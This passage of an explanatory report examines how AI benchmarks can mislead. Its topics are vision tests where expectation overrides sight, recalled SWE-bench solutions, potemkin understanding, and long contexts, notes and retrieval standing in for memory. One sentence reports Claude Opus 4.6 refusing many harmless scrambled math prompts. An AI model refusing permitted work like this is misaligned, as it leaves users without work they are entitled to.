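The scoring also makes the gap look larger. Each picture has six questions and is scored by its worst answer, so one mistake fails it. A model that answered each question correctly 92% of the time, with errors falling at random, would get all six right for about 60% of pictures, and one that was correct 97.5% of the time would do so for 86%. The ordinary pictures were also an easy comparison. When the researchers replaced them with random noise, the models still answered one of the six kinds of question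 correctly about 95% of the time.

### Pictures that words help little with

A model may fail a conflict test because it sees poorly, in which case expectation only supplies what the model failed to see. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested elementary vision with 388 questions of 22 kinds, including following a line through a tangle, counting stacked blocks and finding two identical figures. General knowledge helps little with these tasks, and they usually have no typical answer to fall back on. Sixteen adults averaged 94%.

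Alibaba Cloud has published scores on both BabyVision and MMMU-Pro, a test on which models can answer many of the questions without the pictures. The company lists two BabyVision scores for its own model, Qwen3.5.

| Model | MMMU-Pro | BabyVision |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 79.5% | 34.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 79.0% | 52.3% / 43.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 78.5% | 36.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.6% | 14.2% |

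The first four models score within three points of each other on MMMU-Pro but up to 18 points apart on BabyVision. This is what one would expect if knowledge and reasoning can make up for weak vision on MMMU-Pro but not on BabyVision. All five models date from late 2025 or early 2026, and developers have since released several newer generations, so these scores don't show how well the best models of December 2026 can see.

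Chen and colleagues also gave 20 of the questions to children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12, with 20 children in each group. Most of the models did worse than the average 3-year-old. Gemini 3 Pro did better than the 3-year-olds but scored about 20 points below the 6-year-olds. The comparison is rough because there were so few questions and all the children came from one school population.

The researchers think that models lose visual detail by turning shapes into descriptions. For example, when Gemini 3 Pro had to trace three tangled lines, it described each path in words, such as "curves down" and "runs along the bottom", and switched to the wrong line at a crossing. If words were the only obstacle, models that answer by drawing might do better. The best of three image generators solved 18% of 280 adapted questions, and none solved any mazes. But these were different models, scored differently,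 so this is weak evidence against the explanation.

### Voices that contradict the words

Speech carries information beyond the words, such as the speaker's age and mood. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, a September 2026 review by Xie and Alanwar, describes VoxParadox, a conflict test made up of 2,000 artificial recordings in which the words contradict the voice. For example, a young adult's voice says "I am an elderly adult", or three overlapping voices say that only one person is speaking. Twelve models had to answer from the sound. They were right 6–31% of the time and gave the answer suggested by the words 64% of the time.

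As in the drone example, these models followed words in their input rather than relying on something learned in training, but the effect on a score is similar. In ordinary recordings, people who say they are furious usually sound furious, so a model that processes only the words can appear to recognize emotion in a voice.

VoxParadox found that information about the voice was lost or went unused at two places inside the models. The component that processes sound had often learned to transcribe speech, and its later layers suppressed pitch, volume and the speaker's identity, which matter little for transcription. Some of the information still reached the language model, where probes of its internal activity could detect it, but the answers followed the spoken words.

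Vo and colleagues found something similar for pictures. A probe of image-processing components identified how many legs an animal had with 95% accuracy. This shows that an image component can register an extra leg that the finished system fails to report. The probe must have used models other than the five main ones, which are closed to outside researchers, so it doesn't prove that the same thing happened in those five.

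Long, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding*, tried to find the layer at which a picture starts to affect the answer. They ran ten models with and without the picture and compared the internal activity layer by layer. In the early layers, the difference between the two runs was about the same whether or not the picture changed the answer. From a certain layer on, the difference was much larger when the picture changed the answer. That layer was around 18–20 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 20–22 in Gemma-3-4B.

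They then averaged the difference over all the layers from that point on, as a measure of how much the model used the picture. On a benchmark of pictures that contradict common sense, this measure correlated with correct answers at 0.72 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compared with 0.15 for the earlier layers. Part of the pattern is unavoidable, because the last layers determine the answer and must differ when the answer does. But the measure needs no specially altered pictures, so developers could use it to look for cases in ordinary use where a model ignores the picture.

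### When expectation is the better guide

Relying on expectation is often sensible. Suppose one chicken picture in 10,000 shows three legs, and a viewer mistakes two legs for three in one picture out of 100. In a million pictures, about 100 chickens really have three legs, and the viewer miscounts about 10,000 of the two-legged ones. When the viewer seems to see a third leg, it is there only about 1% of the time, so "two" is the better answer. If the viewer made this mistake only once in a million pictures, a third leg that it saw would almost certainly be real.

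People also combine sources according to how reliable they are. If an image and a sentence both give the position of an object, and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the best estimate is a weighted average in which the image gets this weight:

w = (1/σ_image²) / (1/σ_image² + 1/σ_text²)

Here σ is the typical size of each source's error. If the image is typically off by 1 cm and the sentence by 2 cm, the image should get a weight of 1 / (1 + 1/4), or 80%. A blurrier image should get less weight.

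Xie and Alanwar tested whether six vision-language models follow this principle. The models had to estimate the position of a mark on a line from a picture and a sentence that disagreed slightly. All six gave the picture more weight when it was more reliable relative to the sentence, but they adjusted only 11–82% as much as they should have. Depending on the model, 39–78% of the answers copied the middle of the range stated in the sentence, a cruder method that the averages don't show.

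In a second experiment, they recolored objects in photographs, turning a banana purple, for example. The models reported the color in the picture 64–79% of the time. The researchers asked about either "the banana" or "the object", and naming the banana made the models 4–9 percentage points less likely to report the color in the picture. As the researchers faded the colors in the photographs, the relative effect of the name grew in five of the six models. Expectation should gain influence when the evidence gets weaker, but on a clear photograph the name should make almost no difference.

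Expectation sometimes interferes with how people judge clear evidence too. In the Stroop effect, fluent readers are slower to name the color of green ink when it spells the word "red". People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96% on the altered pictures in the study by Vo and colleagues. But they counted the animals' legs almost perfectly after looking for two seconds, so the extra legs were not hard to see.

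Training a model to distrust its expectations can lower its overall performance. Ma and colleagues tried a method that penalizes Qwen3-VL-8B for answers it would have given without the picture. The model then repeated its expectations 32% of the time instead of 43%, but its score on MMMU-Pro fell from 56% to 42%. Training it on sentences about real exceptions to its strongest expectations worked better. This reduced the rate from 43% to 35%, with an MMMU-Pro score of about 57%.

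### What a conflict test has to control for

A failure is evidence that expectation overrode what the model saw only if the model could have seen the detail. Vo and colleagues showed each picture at three resolutions and found little difference in the results. But a logo fills the same share of the picture at every resolution. The models scored 18% on shoe logos and 0.4% on car logos, which take up much less of the picture.

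The tester should also check that the model can perceive the altered detail when nothing suggests a different answer. Lu and colleagues count a model's answers only if it passes two checks. It must give the usual answer when there is no picture, which confirms that it holds the expectation, and it must answer correctly when the picture, the text and common knowledge all agree. A model can pass the second check from the text or common knowledge alone, so passing doesn't show that it can see the detail the conflict test asks about.

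A better check would keep the visual task and remove the expectation. Before asking about a five-legged dog, a tester could show the model five plain rods of the same size and spacing as the legs and ask how many there are. If it answers five for the rods and four for the dog, expectation is the likely cause of the error. If it gets both wrong, it may be unable to count objects of that size and spacing.

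## Recalled material in place of reasoning

When a model's training data includes test problems and their solutions, the model may recall something it was supposed to work out. It may recall the answer, a method for solving problems of that kind, or the definition of a concept it can't apply.

In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash received only the ID of a programming problem and recalled details of the problem and its published solution, including the line numbers.

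*GIM* (2026), a benchmark of problems that combine several kinds of thinking, includes a puzzle that can reveal when a model recalls a method instead of reasoning. A traveler has to cross a river with a wolf, a goat and a cabbage, which takes seven crossings in the well-known version. In this version, the traveler weighs 60 kg, the raft carries 70 kg, and there is also a dove that provides 5 kg of lift. The traveler can take the 10 kg goat across, return alone, and then take the 10 kg wolf, the 1 kg cabbage and the 1 kg dove. That makes three crossings, but a model that follows the familiar solution will answer seven.

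*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a recalled definition. GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, then wrote lines that didn't fit the scheme.

These cases require different tests. A model that remembers only answers will fail on a new problem of a familiar type, but one that remembers the method can solve it. A tester has to change the problem so that the usual method gives the wrong answer to detect a recalled method, and has to ask the model to use a concept to detect a definition it can recite but not apply.

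### Recalled answers

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from 12 public software projects. The model receives a project's code and a bug report, and automatic tests check the model's fix. The original programmers' fixes are also public, so a model may have seen them in training.

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models the report and the project's name but none of the code, and asked which file needed to change. The table shows the results for OpenAI's o3, which did best. The last column leaves out reports that contained file paths or similar clues.

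| Source of the problems | Named a correct file | Without clues in the report |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 70% |
| Rest of SWE-bench | 69% | 63% |
| Mostly newer problems, same projects | 59% | 50% |
| Other popular projects | 55% | 47% |

A model can name the file that contains a fault without recalling the repair. Programmers who know a project well can often guess where a fault lies, and o3 named the right file about half the time even for projects outside the benchmark. Its accuracy fell from 76% on the benchmark's problems to 59% on newer problems from the same projects. That drop is better evidence of recall, though the newer problems may also have been harder.

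Matches in exact wording are stronger evidence of recall. Liang and colleagues deleted the functions that needed repair and asked models to write them from the report, the function names and the rest of the file. On SWE-bench Verified, 34.9% of the five-token sequences that Claude 4 Opus wrote matched the official repair, compared with 18.2% on the newer problems from the same projects. In another test, the researchers showed models only the code before a faulty passage. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one official repair exactly for 31.6% of the problems, and o3-mini did so for 11.7%. Some repairs may be short enough to guess, and the researchers didn't repeat this test on other benchmarks.

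In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. It had found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce repairs or details of some problems. It had also examined 138 problems that o3 often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. For example, some tests required a function name that wasn't given in the problem.

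The two faults make each other worse, because a model can pass an unfair test by remembering what the test requires. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a setting called "edit_only", which the problem description did not specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that a later version of the software had introduced this setting.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, since it had found fewer and milder signs of recall there. It later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* because it estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. By then the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

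Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, measured how much scores on SWE-bench Verified depend on recognizing the projects. To disguise each project without changing what its code does, they reworded the fault reports, reordered and rewrote some of the code, and renamed files and functions. For instance, "QuerySet" could become "LedgerSuite".

| Model | Original projects | Disguised projects | Share of score kept |
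|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 92% |
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 76% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 75% |

The researchers tested the Gemini model only on the 300 problems with the strongest signs of recall, so its result isn't directly comparable with the others. In the other three models, changing the names had the largest effect, which by itself lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points. Rewording the reports lowered scores by two points at most.

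The disguise might lower scores even if the models remembered nothing, because sensible names help any programmer and "Ledger" is a poor name for a database query. To test this, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini 110 problems that were newer than the model. It solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise, and the researchers conclude that the disguise does not make problems harder. But if the model had again lost about a quarter of its successes, it would still have solved 14 or 15, and chance could easily hide a difference that small.

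The models kept at least three quarters of their scores, so most of their success did not depend on familiar names. In one case the model submitted the same repair for the original project and the disguised one, but took 37 steps on the original and 217 on the disguised version. Recognizing the project had saved it work it could do anyway.

### Recalled methods

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) changed the rules of 11 familiar tasks to test whether models were relying on recalled methods. One task was addition in base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8. In ordinary arithmetic 27 + 35 is 62, but in base 9 it is 63, because you carry at nine instead of ten. Other tasks included running programs in an invented version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0, and finding chords on a guitar with retuned strings.

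A model might fail such a task because it misunderstood the new rule, so Wu and colleagues added simple checks, such as asking which number comes next in base 9. GPT-4 and three other models beat chance on most of the altered tasks but did consistently worse than on the usual versions. The researchers conclude that the models had some general skill but also relied on procedures that worked only under the usual rules. The drop doesn't prove that the models were reciting, since a person who has only added in base 10 would probably also make more mistakes in base 9.

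Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made smaller changes in *GSM-Symbolic*. They wrote 50 variants of each of 100 grade-school math questions from a public benchmark, changing the names and numbers. The 25 models they tested generally did worse on the variants, which the researchers took as a sign that the models were not genuinely reasoning. In another version, adding a single clause to a question lowered accuracy by up to 65%.

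In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) repeated the basic experiment with 20 of the original models. They point out that the 50 variants of a question are not independent evidence, because a model that can't solve one variant will probably fail many of the others. After allowing for this, they found a statistically significant change in only eight models. The variants also contained larger numbers than the original questions, which made the arithmetic harder. When they corrected for that too, only four models still showed a significant change.

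The causes also differed between models. The drop in phi-2 disappeared when the model could write a program to do the calculation, which suggests that it had trouble with arithmetic rather than reasoning. Długosz and colleagues found no explanation for the drops in gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B except reliance on learned patterns.

This reanalysis weakens the original conclusion but doesn't show that the other 12 models were unaffected. With only 100 original questions, a real drop of a few points can fall short of statistical significance. All 20 models were also older and had fewer than 30 billion parameters.

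*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, published in August 2026, altered the same 100 questions in newer ways. It found that irrelevant information caused a collapse only in GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, and that stronger models handled most changes to wording and format.

Some failures on questions with added information may not be errors of reasoning. Suppose Maria picks 40 apples, five of them are bruised, and the question is how many she has. The expected answer is 40, but a model that answers 35 may have assumed that the bruised apples were mentioned for a reason. A fair test has to use details that no sensible reader would include in the calculation.

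Changing the conditions of a well-known puzzle is a harsher test, because the familiar solution then gives a wrong answer. In *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025), such changes to simple problems in Chinese lowered leading models' performance by more than 50%, and instructions and worked examples did not fix this. The river puzzle in *GIM* tests 2026 models in a similar way. Four leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.796 out of 1 on it. Graders gave partial credit, so the score is not the share of correct final answers, but the models were evidently not just repeating the standard solution. One puzzle is too little evidence to say how much of the earlier weakness remains.

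In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) scrambled the text of competition math problems from 2024 and 2025 in 13 ways, such as reversing the words or arranging the letters in a zigzag. They told the models how to undo each change. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro coped well, while models with publicly available weights lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average. Claude Opus 4.6 also did badly, but largely because it refused many of the prompts, and refusals don't measure mathematical ability.

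Good results on this test are not evidence against recall. Scrambling a problem leaves its numbers and answer unchanged, so a model that unscrambles it may recognize the problem and remember the solution.

### Recalled definitions

Schools can use a few questions to test whether students understand a concept, even though the concept has countless uses. Mancoridis and colleagues explain why this works for people and why it may not for language models.

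They call any way of deciding which examples fit a concept an interpretation:

f: X → {0, 1}

Here X is the set of all texts relevant to the concept, and an interpretation f gives 1 for the texts it accepts and 0 for those it rejects. One interpretation, f*, is correct. People hold only a limited set of interpretations, F_h, because they misunderstand things in predictable ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will define haikus incorrectly and write them incorrectly too.

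An examiner can therefore choose a small set of questions, S, that nobody with a human misunderstanding would answer entirely correctly. The researchers call this a keystone set:

if f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A test can show that a person understands a concept if its questions rule out the ways people misunderstand it. If models can misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't, a model may answer every question correctly and still have the wrong interpretation. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

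A small example shows why that assumption matters. Suppose there are only four questions about a concept, and one asks for its definition. If people either understand the concept and get all four right, or misunderstand it and get all four wrong, the definition question alone is enough to tell them apart. But if a model can get any combination of questions right and wrong, 16 combinations are possible. A correct definition rules out only eight of them, and in seven of the remaining eight the model gets at least one other question wrong.

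To measure how often this happens, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to decide whether examples fit a concept, produce their own examples, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit. The table covers only concepts that a model had defined correctly.

| Task | Published failure rate | Answers that were wrong |
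|---|---|---|
| Classify an example | 0.55 | 27.5% |
| Produce an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example | 0.40 | 40% |

The researchers doubled the share of wrong answers to get the first rate, so that random guessing, which would be right half the time on that task, would count as a failure rate of 1. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that the models classified almost three quarters of the examples correctly, not that they got 55% wrong, which would be worse than guessing.

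One objection is that a single definition is an easy test even for people, since students can also memorize definitions they don't understand. The researchers therefore simulated a stricter standard that required several correct classifications as well as the definition, but performance on further questions improved only modestly. More seriously, they did not give people the same tasks, so we don't know how often people would fail. They only present examples of mistakes that they believe no person who understood the concept would make.

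The researchers also asked each model to judge examples it had produced. After undoing the same doubling, models contradicted themselves in about 11% of cases on average. The rate was 32% for GPT-4o and less than 2% for o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering. Some models therefore applied a concept inconsistently, rather than consistently applying a mistaken version of it.

In a final, automated test, models wrote new questions about a concept, answered them, and graded the answers. The grade was wrong or inconsistent about 31% of the time, which the researchers describe as a lower limit on misunderstanding. But a slip in grading can count as a failure to understand, as one of their examples shows. Claude 3.5 was asked how two people are related if the grandfather of one person's father and the grandfather of the other person's mother were brothers. It correctly answered that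 they are third cousins, then did not accept its own answer.

The models may plausibly have recalled the definitions, because standard definitions appear in many textbooks and websites, while a newly written example does not. None of these tests shows this directly. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the failure rates don't describe current models.

### What failure on an altered problem proves

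Researchers often argue that a model lacks an ability because it fails on altered versions of a problem. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, set out the argument in three steps:

1. A model that has an ability should succeed on every type of task for which the ability is sufficient.
2. The model fails on one of these tasks.
3. We should therefore be less confident that it has the ability, because the ability no longer best explains its successes.

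They compare this to a student who does well on a tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on anyone else's. The tutor would reasonably suspect that the student had memorized the answers.

Grzankowski and colleagues accept that such failures can be informative, but they argue that a failure counts against an ability only if nothing else explains it equally well. For example, language models often miscounted the letter r in "strawberry". The model receives the word as a few chunks of text called tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as ten letters, so its mistake is closer to a problem of perception than to an inability to count. The same difficulty could affect some of the literary tasks in Mancoridis and colleagues' study, since rhymes and syllables depend on sounds that the tokens don't directly represent.

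People also fail on altered questions. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", even though they know it was Noah. They have matched the question to a familiar pattern, much as a model does when it gives the standard answer to an altered puzzle. Their mistake doesn't show that they can't reason or don't know the story.

How much a failure should lower our confidence depends on how likely a capable model would be to fail too. Bayes' rule expresses this:

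P(able | fails) = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·u)

Here p is the probability that the model has the ability before we see the result, a is the chance that a model with the ability fails, and u is the chance that a model without it fails. Suppose p is 50% and u is 90%. If a is 10%, a failure lowers the probability that the model has the ability from 50% to 10%. If the altered problem is so confusing that a is 60%, the probability falls only to 40%.

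The dispute over theory of mind shows how hard it can be to rule out other explanations. Grzankowski and colleagues cite Ullman (2023) as an example of the argument from failure, because Ullman drew skeptical conclusions from models' sensitivity to small changes in theory-of-mind tests. In the story of Maxi, someone moves his chocolate from a blue cupboard to a green one while he is away. If the cupboards have glass doors, he will see on his return that the chocolate is in the green one, and should look there.

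A model that still answers "blue" may be repeating the usual answer to this kind of story, or it may be able to reason about beliefs but have overlooked that Maxi can see the chocolate through the glass. A tester can check for this oversight by asking whether Maxi can see the chocolate from where he is standing, much as Wu and colleagues checked whether models understood base 9. If the model answers yes but still sends him to the blue cupboard, the mistake more likely comes from its reasoning about what he believes.

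A correct answer is ambiguous too, because once researchers publish an altered story, later models may recall it, just as earlier models may have recalled the original. New variants, with a separate check on each fact the answer depends on, would be more informative than the original or a well-known alteration.

### Proofs that did not exist before

The strongest evidence that models can reason comes from problems nobody had solved. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The company published the proof with *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The proof also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room is needed to turn a needle. Mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

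No one had written this proof before, so the models could not have recalled it. It also exists in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so it can't be fluent writing that merely looks like mathematics.

The models may well have recalled techniques and earlier results and combined them in a new way. Human mathematicians do this too, and finding a combination that solves an open problem is a central part of mathematical reasoning. Even if the models also failed many times, that would mean the ability was unreliable or took a lot of computation to use, not that it was missing.

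The new proofs show that language models can do more than recite, but not that they reason whenever they could. A model capable of an original proof may still remember the answer to a published problem, and such recall can inflate its score on public problems. The results on SWE-bench Verified are therefore compatible with the new proofs.

The proofs are also weaker evidence of how well a model reasons in fields where no program can check each step. In mathematics, developers can use such checks to reward valid arguments during training and to discard invalid ones afterward. A medical diagnosis or a legal argument can be persuasive and wrong, and the mistake may be discovered much later or never. Skill in constructing proofs may help in these fields, but it doesn't supply missing facts or show which uncertain facts deserve more weight.

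Comparable evidence in medicine could come from cases that doctors diagnosed only after a model's training had ended. A test would need many such cases, because a model can name the right disease by luck but is very unlikely to produce a long, valid proof that way.

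## Long contexts, notes and search in place of memory

A model can recall a published solution from its training, but it can't learn from its own work in the same way. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers, and AI companies normally freeze them before release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* explains that companies may later train a new version on user feedback, but a model doesn't learn while people talk to it. It can use information from today's conversation tomorrow only if other software saves a record.

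Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares language models to the main character of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. Models have several aids of this kind, including long contexts, notes and search, and some work well enough to hide the missing ability.

### What a test of memory requires

Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero for long-term memory storage. Their tests require an AI system to keep information from one session to a later one with its external tools switched off. In one example, the system learns the names and hobbies of several fictional people and must answer questions about them after 48 hours' worth of other experiences. In another, a user tells the system how to sign off emails, then checks after a week's worth of experiences whether it still signs off that way without a reminder.

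The new session matters because a model can reread what it was told earlier in the same session. The context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, holds the conversation so far and any documents the user has added. Hendrycks and colleagues count this as working memory.

Programmers use a very long context window in place of stored memory when they give a model an entire codebase to read. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this is expensive, overloads the model's attention, and fails on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated information. They write that this capability contortion and the other one, using search in place of reliable recall, can create a "brittle illusion of general capability".

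If the illusion is brittle, these substitutes for memory should work under some conditions and fail under others. Researchers have since measured where several of them fail.

### The context window

A context window gives a model the exact wording of a document immediately, without any training. Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026), in *LEAPS*, tested how well 30 models use this material, with inputs of up to 512,000 tokens, about the length of several novels. They compared three abilities:

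- **Recall** is finding a fact stated in the input.
- **State tracking** is working out the current situation from a series of changes, such as where a ball is after someone has swapped the cups many times.
- **Pattern learning** is making predictions from many examples, such as a chess player's next move from earlier games.

The leading models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, had nearly perfect recall at the full length, but on three of the state-tracking tasks they often did no better than a naive strategy. Among models tested at several lengths, performance on state tracking and pattern learning fell by as much as 80% between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens.

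State tracking is difficult because a single missed change can make the final answer wrong. If a model handles each change correctly 99.9% of the time and any mistake ruins the answer, it will be right about 90% of the time after 100 changes, but only about 37% of the time after 1,000.

The decline in pattern learning is more informative about memory. More examples should make prediction easier, just as people can usually predict a colleague's decisions better after working with her for a month than after a day. The models' scores sometimes rose at moderate context lengths but then fell at longer ones.

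These results show what a context window can do by itself, because the researchers told the models not to use code for state tracking. Some models ran out of space while listing every step. An agent, a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps, could easily follow the cups with a short program.

Long inputs also cause problems in ordinary question answering. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) reports that 11 models lost an average of 23.9 percentage points as inputs grew from 32,000 to 200,000 tokens. One of them, GLM 4.7, lost only 3 points by 128,000 tokens but 29 by 200,000, so a good result at one length doesn't guarantee one at a greater length. On *CorpusQA* (2026), which requires analysis across many documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80% at 128,000 tokens and 51% at a million.

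Accuracy also depends on where the information is in the input. *General Decision Models* (2026) found that three recent models were least accurate when the evidence was near the middle, even with inputs of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. When the material no longer fits in the context window, software has to cut some of it. *LOCA-bench* (2026) describes agents that lost earlier content this way and had to repeat their work to recover it.

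### Written notes and summaries

An agent can also write notes for its later sessions. According to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), an analysis of the source code of coding agents, Google's Gemini CLI adds notes to a file named GEMINI.md and loads it at the start of future sessions. People can read, correct or delete such notes more easily than something stored in a model's weights. Many agents also write a summary when their context window fills up. *Prosaic Continual Learning* points out that notes and summaries are the same technique, since both are shortened records that a model writes for its own later use.

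Notes can help. *MemGUI-Bench* (2026) tested 11 agents that operate mobile phones and found that those with long-term memory improved two to four times as much over repeated attempts as those without it. But only two of the agents had long-term memory, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures how much agents learn from experience in six kinds of work. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with uninformative table names. Prices are in cents for electronics and dollars for everything else. An agent that remembers these quirks can answer later questions with fewer exploratory queries. Halfway through, the researchers reorganize the database, and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

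A strong model might do well without learning anything, so the researchers also run each system with no access to its earlier experience. They then calculate its gain:

gain = (r₁ − r₀) / (r_max − r₀)

Here r₁ is the average score with experience, r₀ is the score without it, and r_max is the best possible score. A system that improves from 40 to 55 out of 100 has a gain of 15/60, or 25%. The table compares three ways of carrying experience forward. Mem0 is a program that extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant at each step.

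| Model | Everything kept in context | Notepad | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | not reported |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | 20.2% ± 5.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% ± 3.8 | 9.4% ± 3.0 | not reported |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping everything in context works better than dedicated memory systems. The results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 support this, as do those for GPT-5.4 with a notepad. But GPT-5.4 gained as much from Mem0 as from the full context, and Gemini 3.1 Pro may have gained slightly more from notes. Notes also didn't always save money, since a full run with Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost about $32 with a notepad and about $30 with everything in context.

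The best system achieved only a quarter of the possible improvement. Agents often held on to mistaken early beliefs despite feedback that their answers were wrong. The tasks were sequences of tens of problems, much shorter than many real projects, so they don't show how well notes work over several months.

### Retrieval from a database

When the notes no longer fit in the context window, software can store them in a database and give the model only the relevant ones. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) reports that most systems use a vector database, which represents each text as a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings have similar lists, so the database can find the entries whose lists are closest to that of the current question. This works with far more text than any model can read at once, though each search takes time. It can fail when the useful entry doesn't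 resemble the question, or when the answer depends on more entries than the software retrieves.

In *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026) compare retrieval to consulting a diary. Someone who has written down a lesson benefits from it only if she thinks to look it up, but someone who has absorbed it can use it anywhere.

They also give a mathematical argument. Suppose a job involves k concepts, and an agent has to know what happens when any two of them are combined. There are N = k(k − 1)/2 possible pairs. If the database contains the answers for n of them, and the model can work out the others with an accuracy of at most a, its overall accuracy is at most

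n/N + (1 − n/N) · a

One hundred concepts form 4,950 pairs. If the model gets 60% of the unfamiliar pairs right, the database needs 3,713 examples for the agent to reach 90% overall. If a simple rule governs all the pairs, a model that could update its weights might learn it from far fewer.

The argument depends on the value of a. A model that can already work out 90% of the unfamiliar pairs from a few examples doesn't need such a large database, and the advantage of updating the weights may disappear. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and haven't compared the two approaches on a leading model with equal computing power. Some of the earlier studies they review favor retrieval for adding facts, while one found that agents did better when their reflections on past work were trained into the weights, especially on new types of questions.

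### Web search

Web search gives a model facts that are too recent or too obscure for it to recall reliably. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that search hides two weaknesses. One is that models misremember what they learned in training. In their assessment, GPT-5 got no points for avoiding invented facts. One sample question is about Napoleon's strategy in his South African campaign, and the correct response is that he never fought there. A model with search can check this, but it may not search when it is confident in a false memory.

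The other weakness is that the model has no memory of its own experiences. The web contains no record of what a user said to it last Tuesday. A company can also let the model search private documents, but Hendrycks and colleagues maintain that looking up facts can't replace the kind of memory that lets a person learn from experience.

### Models that update their own weights

Continual learning means a system keeps learning after its release. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a long-term memory might be a small added module that keeps adjusting the weights. Researchers have built systems that do this, but S&P Global (2026) noted in February that most generative AI systems in use don't update their weights as they work. The examples published in late 2026 are experiments rather than widely used products.

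*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared updating a model's weights with keeping its past attempts in context. The researchers gave a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, 109 tasks in four environments, such as fixing a particular program or querying a particular database. The model succeeded on 28.8% of tasks without access to earlier experience, 49.4% with its earlier attempts in context, and 51.6% when the researchers also updated its weights.

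The context therefore provided nearly all of the improvement. With past attempts in its context, the model looked up less information about the environment, which saved effort, but it also often skipped inspecting the current task and checking its solution. Updating the weights helped restore these steps. This is some evidence that the model learns different things from the two methods, though the final improvement was only about two percentage points and a larger model might behave differently.

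In another experiment, Jiajun Fan and colleagues let a model with 27 billion parameters edit its own weights. *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model studied math problems it had failed, often because it ran out of space before finishing. It then weakened an internal pattern associated with those failures, and its accuracy on 490 new problems rose by 6.6 points. The change was lasting, but it corrected a recurring fault and doesn't show that a model can store a memory of what happened yesterday.

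Companies also have reasons to keep weights frozen. Once a model is released, people test it, review its security and approve it for particular uses. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that these checks apply to one set of weights and are no longer valid if the weights change. Repeated updates can also make a model forget its earlier training.

Opinions differ on how much this matters. *Are we in a continual learning overhang?* treats learning from experience as a major missing ability that new methods may soon supply. *Prosaic Continual Learning* expects better notes and longer contexts to become quite useful substitutes for it, without any change to the model's weights.

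### Whether a working substitute counts

Hendrycks and colleagues switch off external tools because they want to measure the ability itself. One could object that this assumes an AI system should be organized like a person. A future system might do everything an educated adult can do while keeping all its experiences in files. Without those files, it would score zero for memory storage, so it could never count as AGI under their definition.

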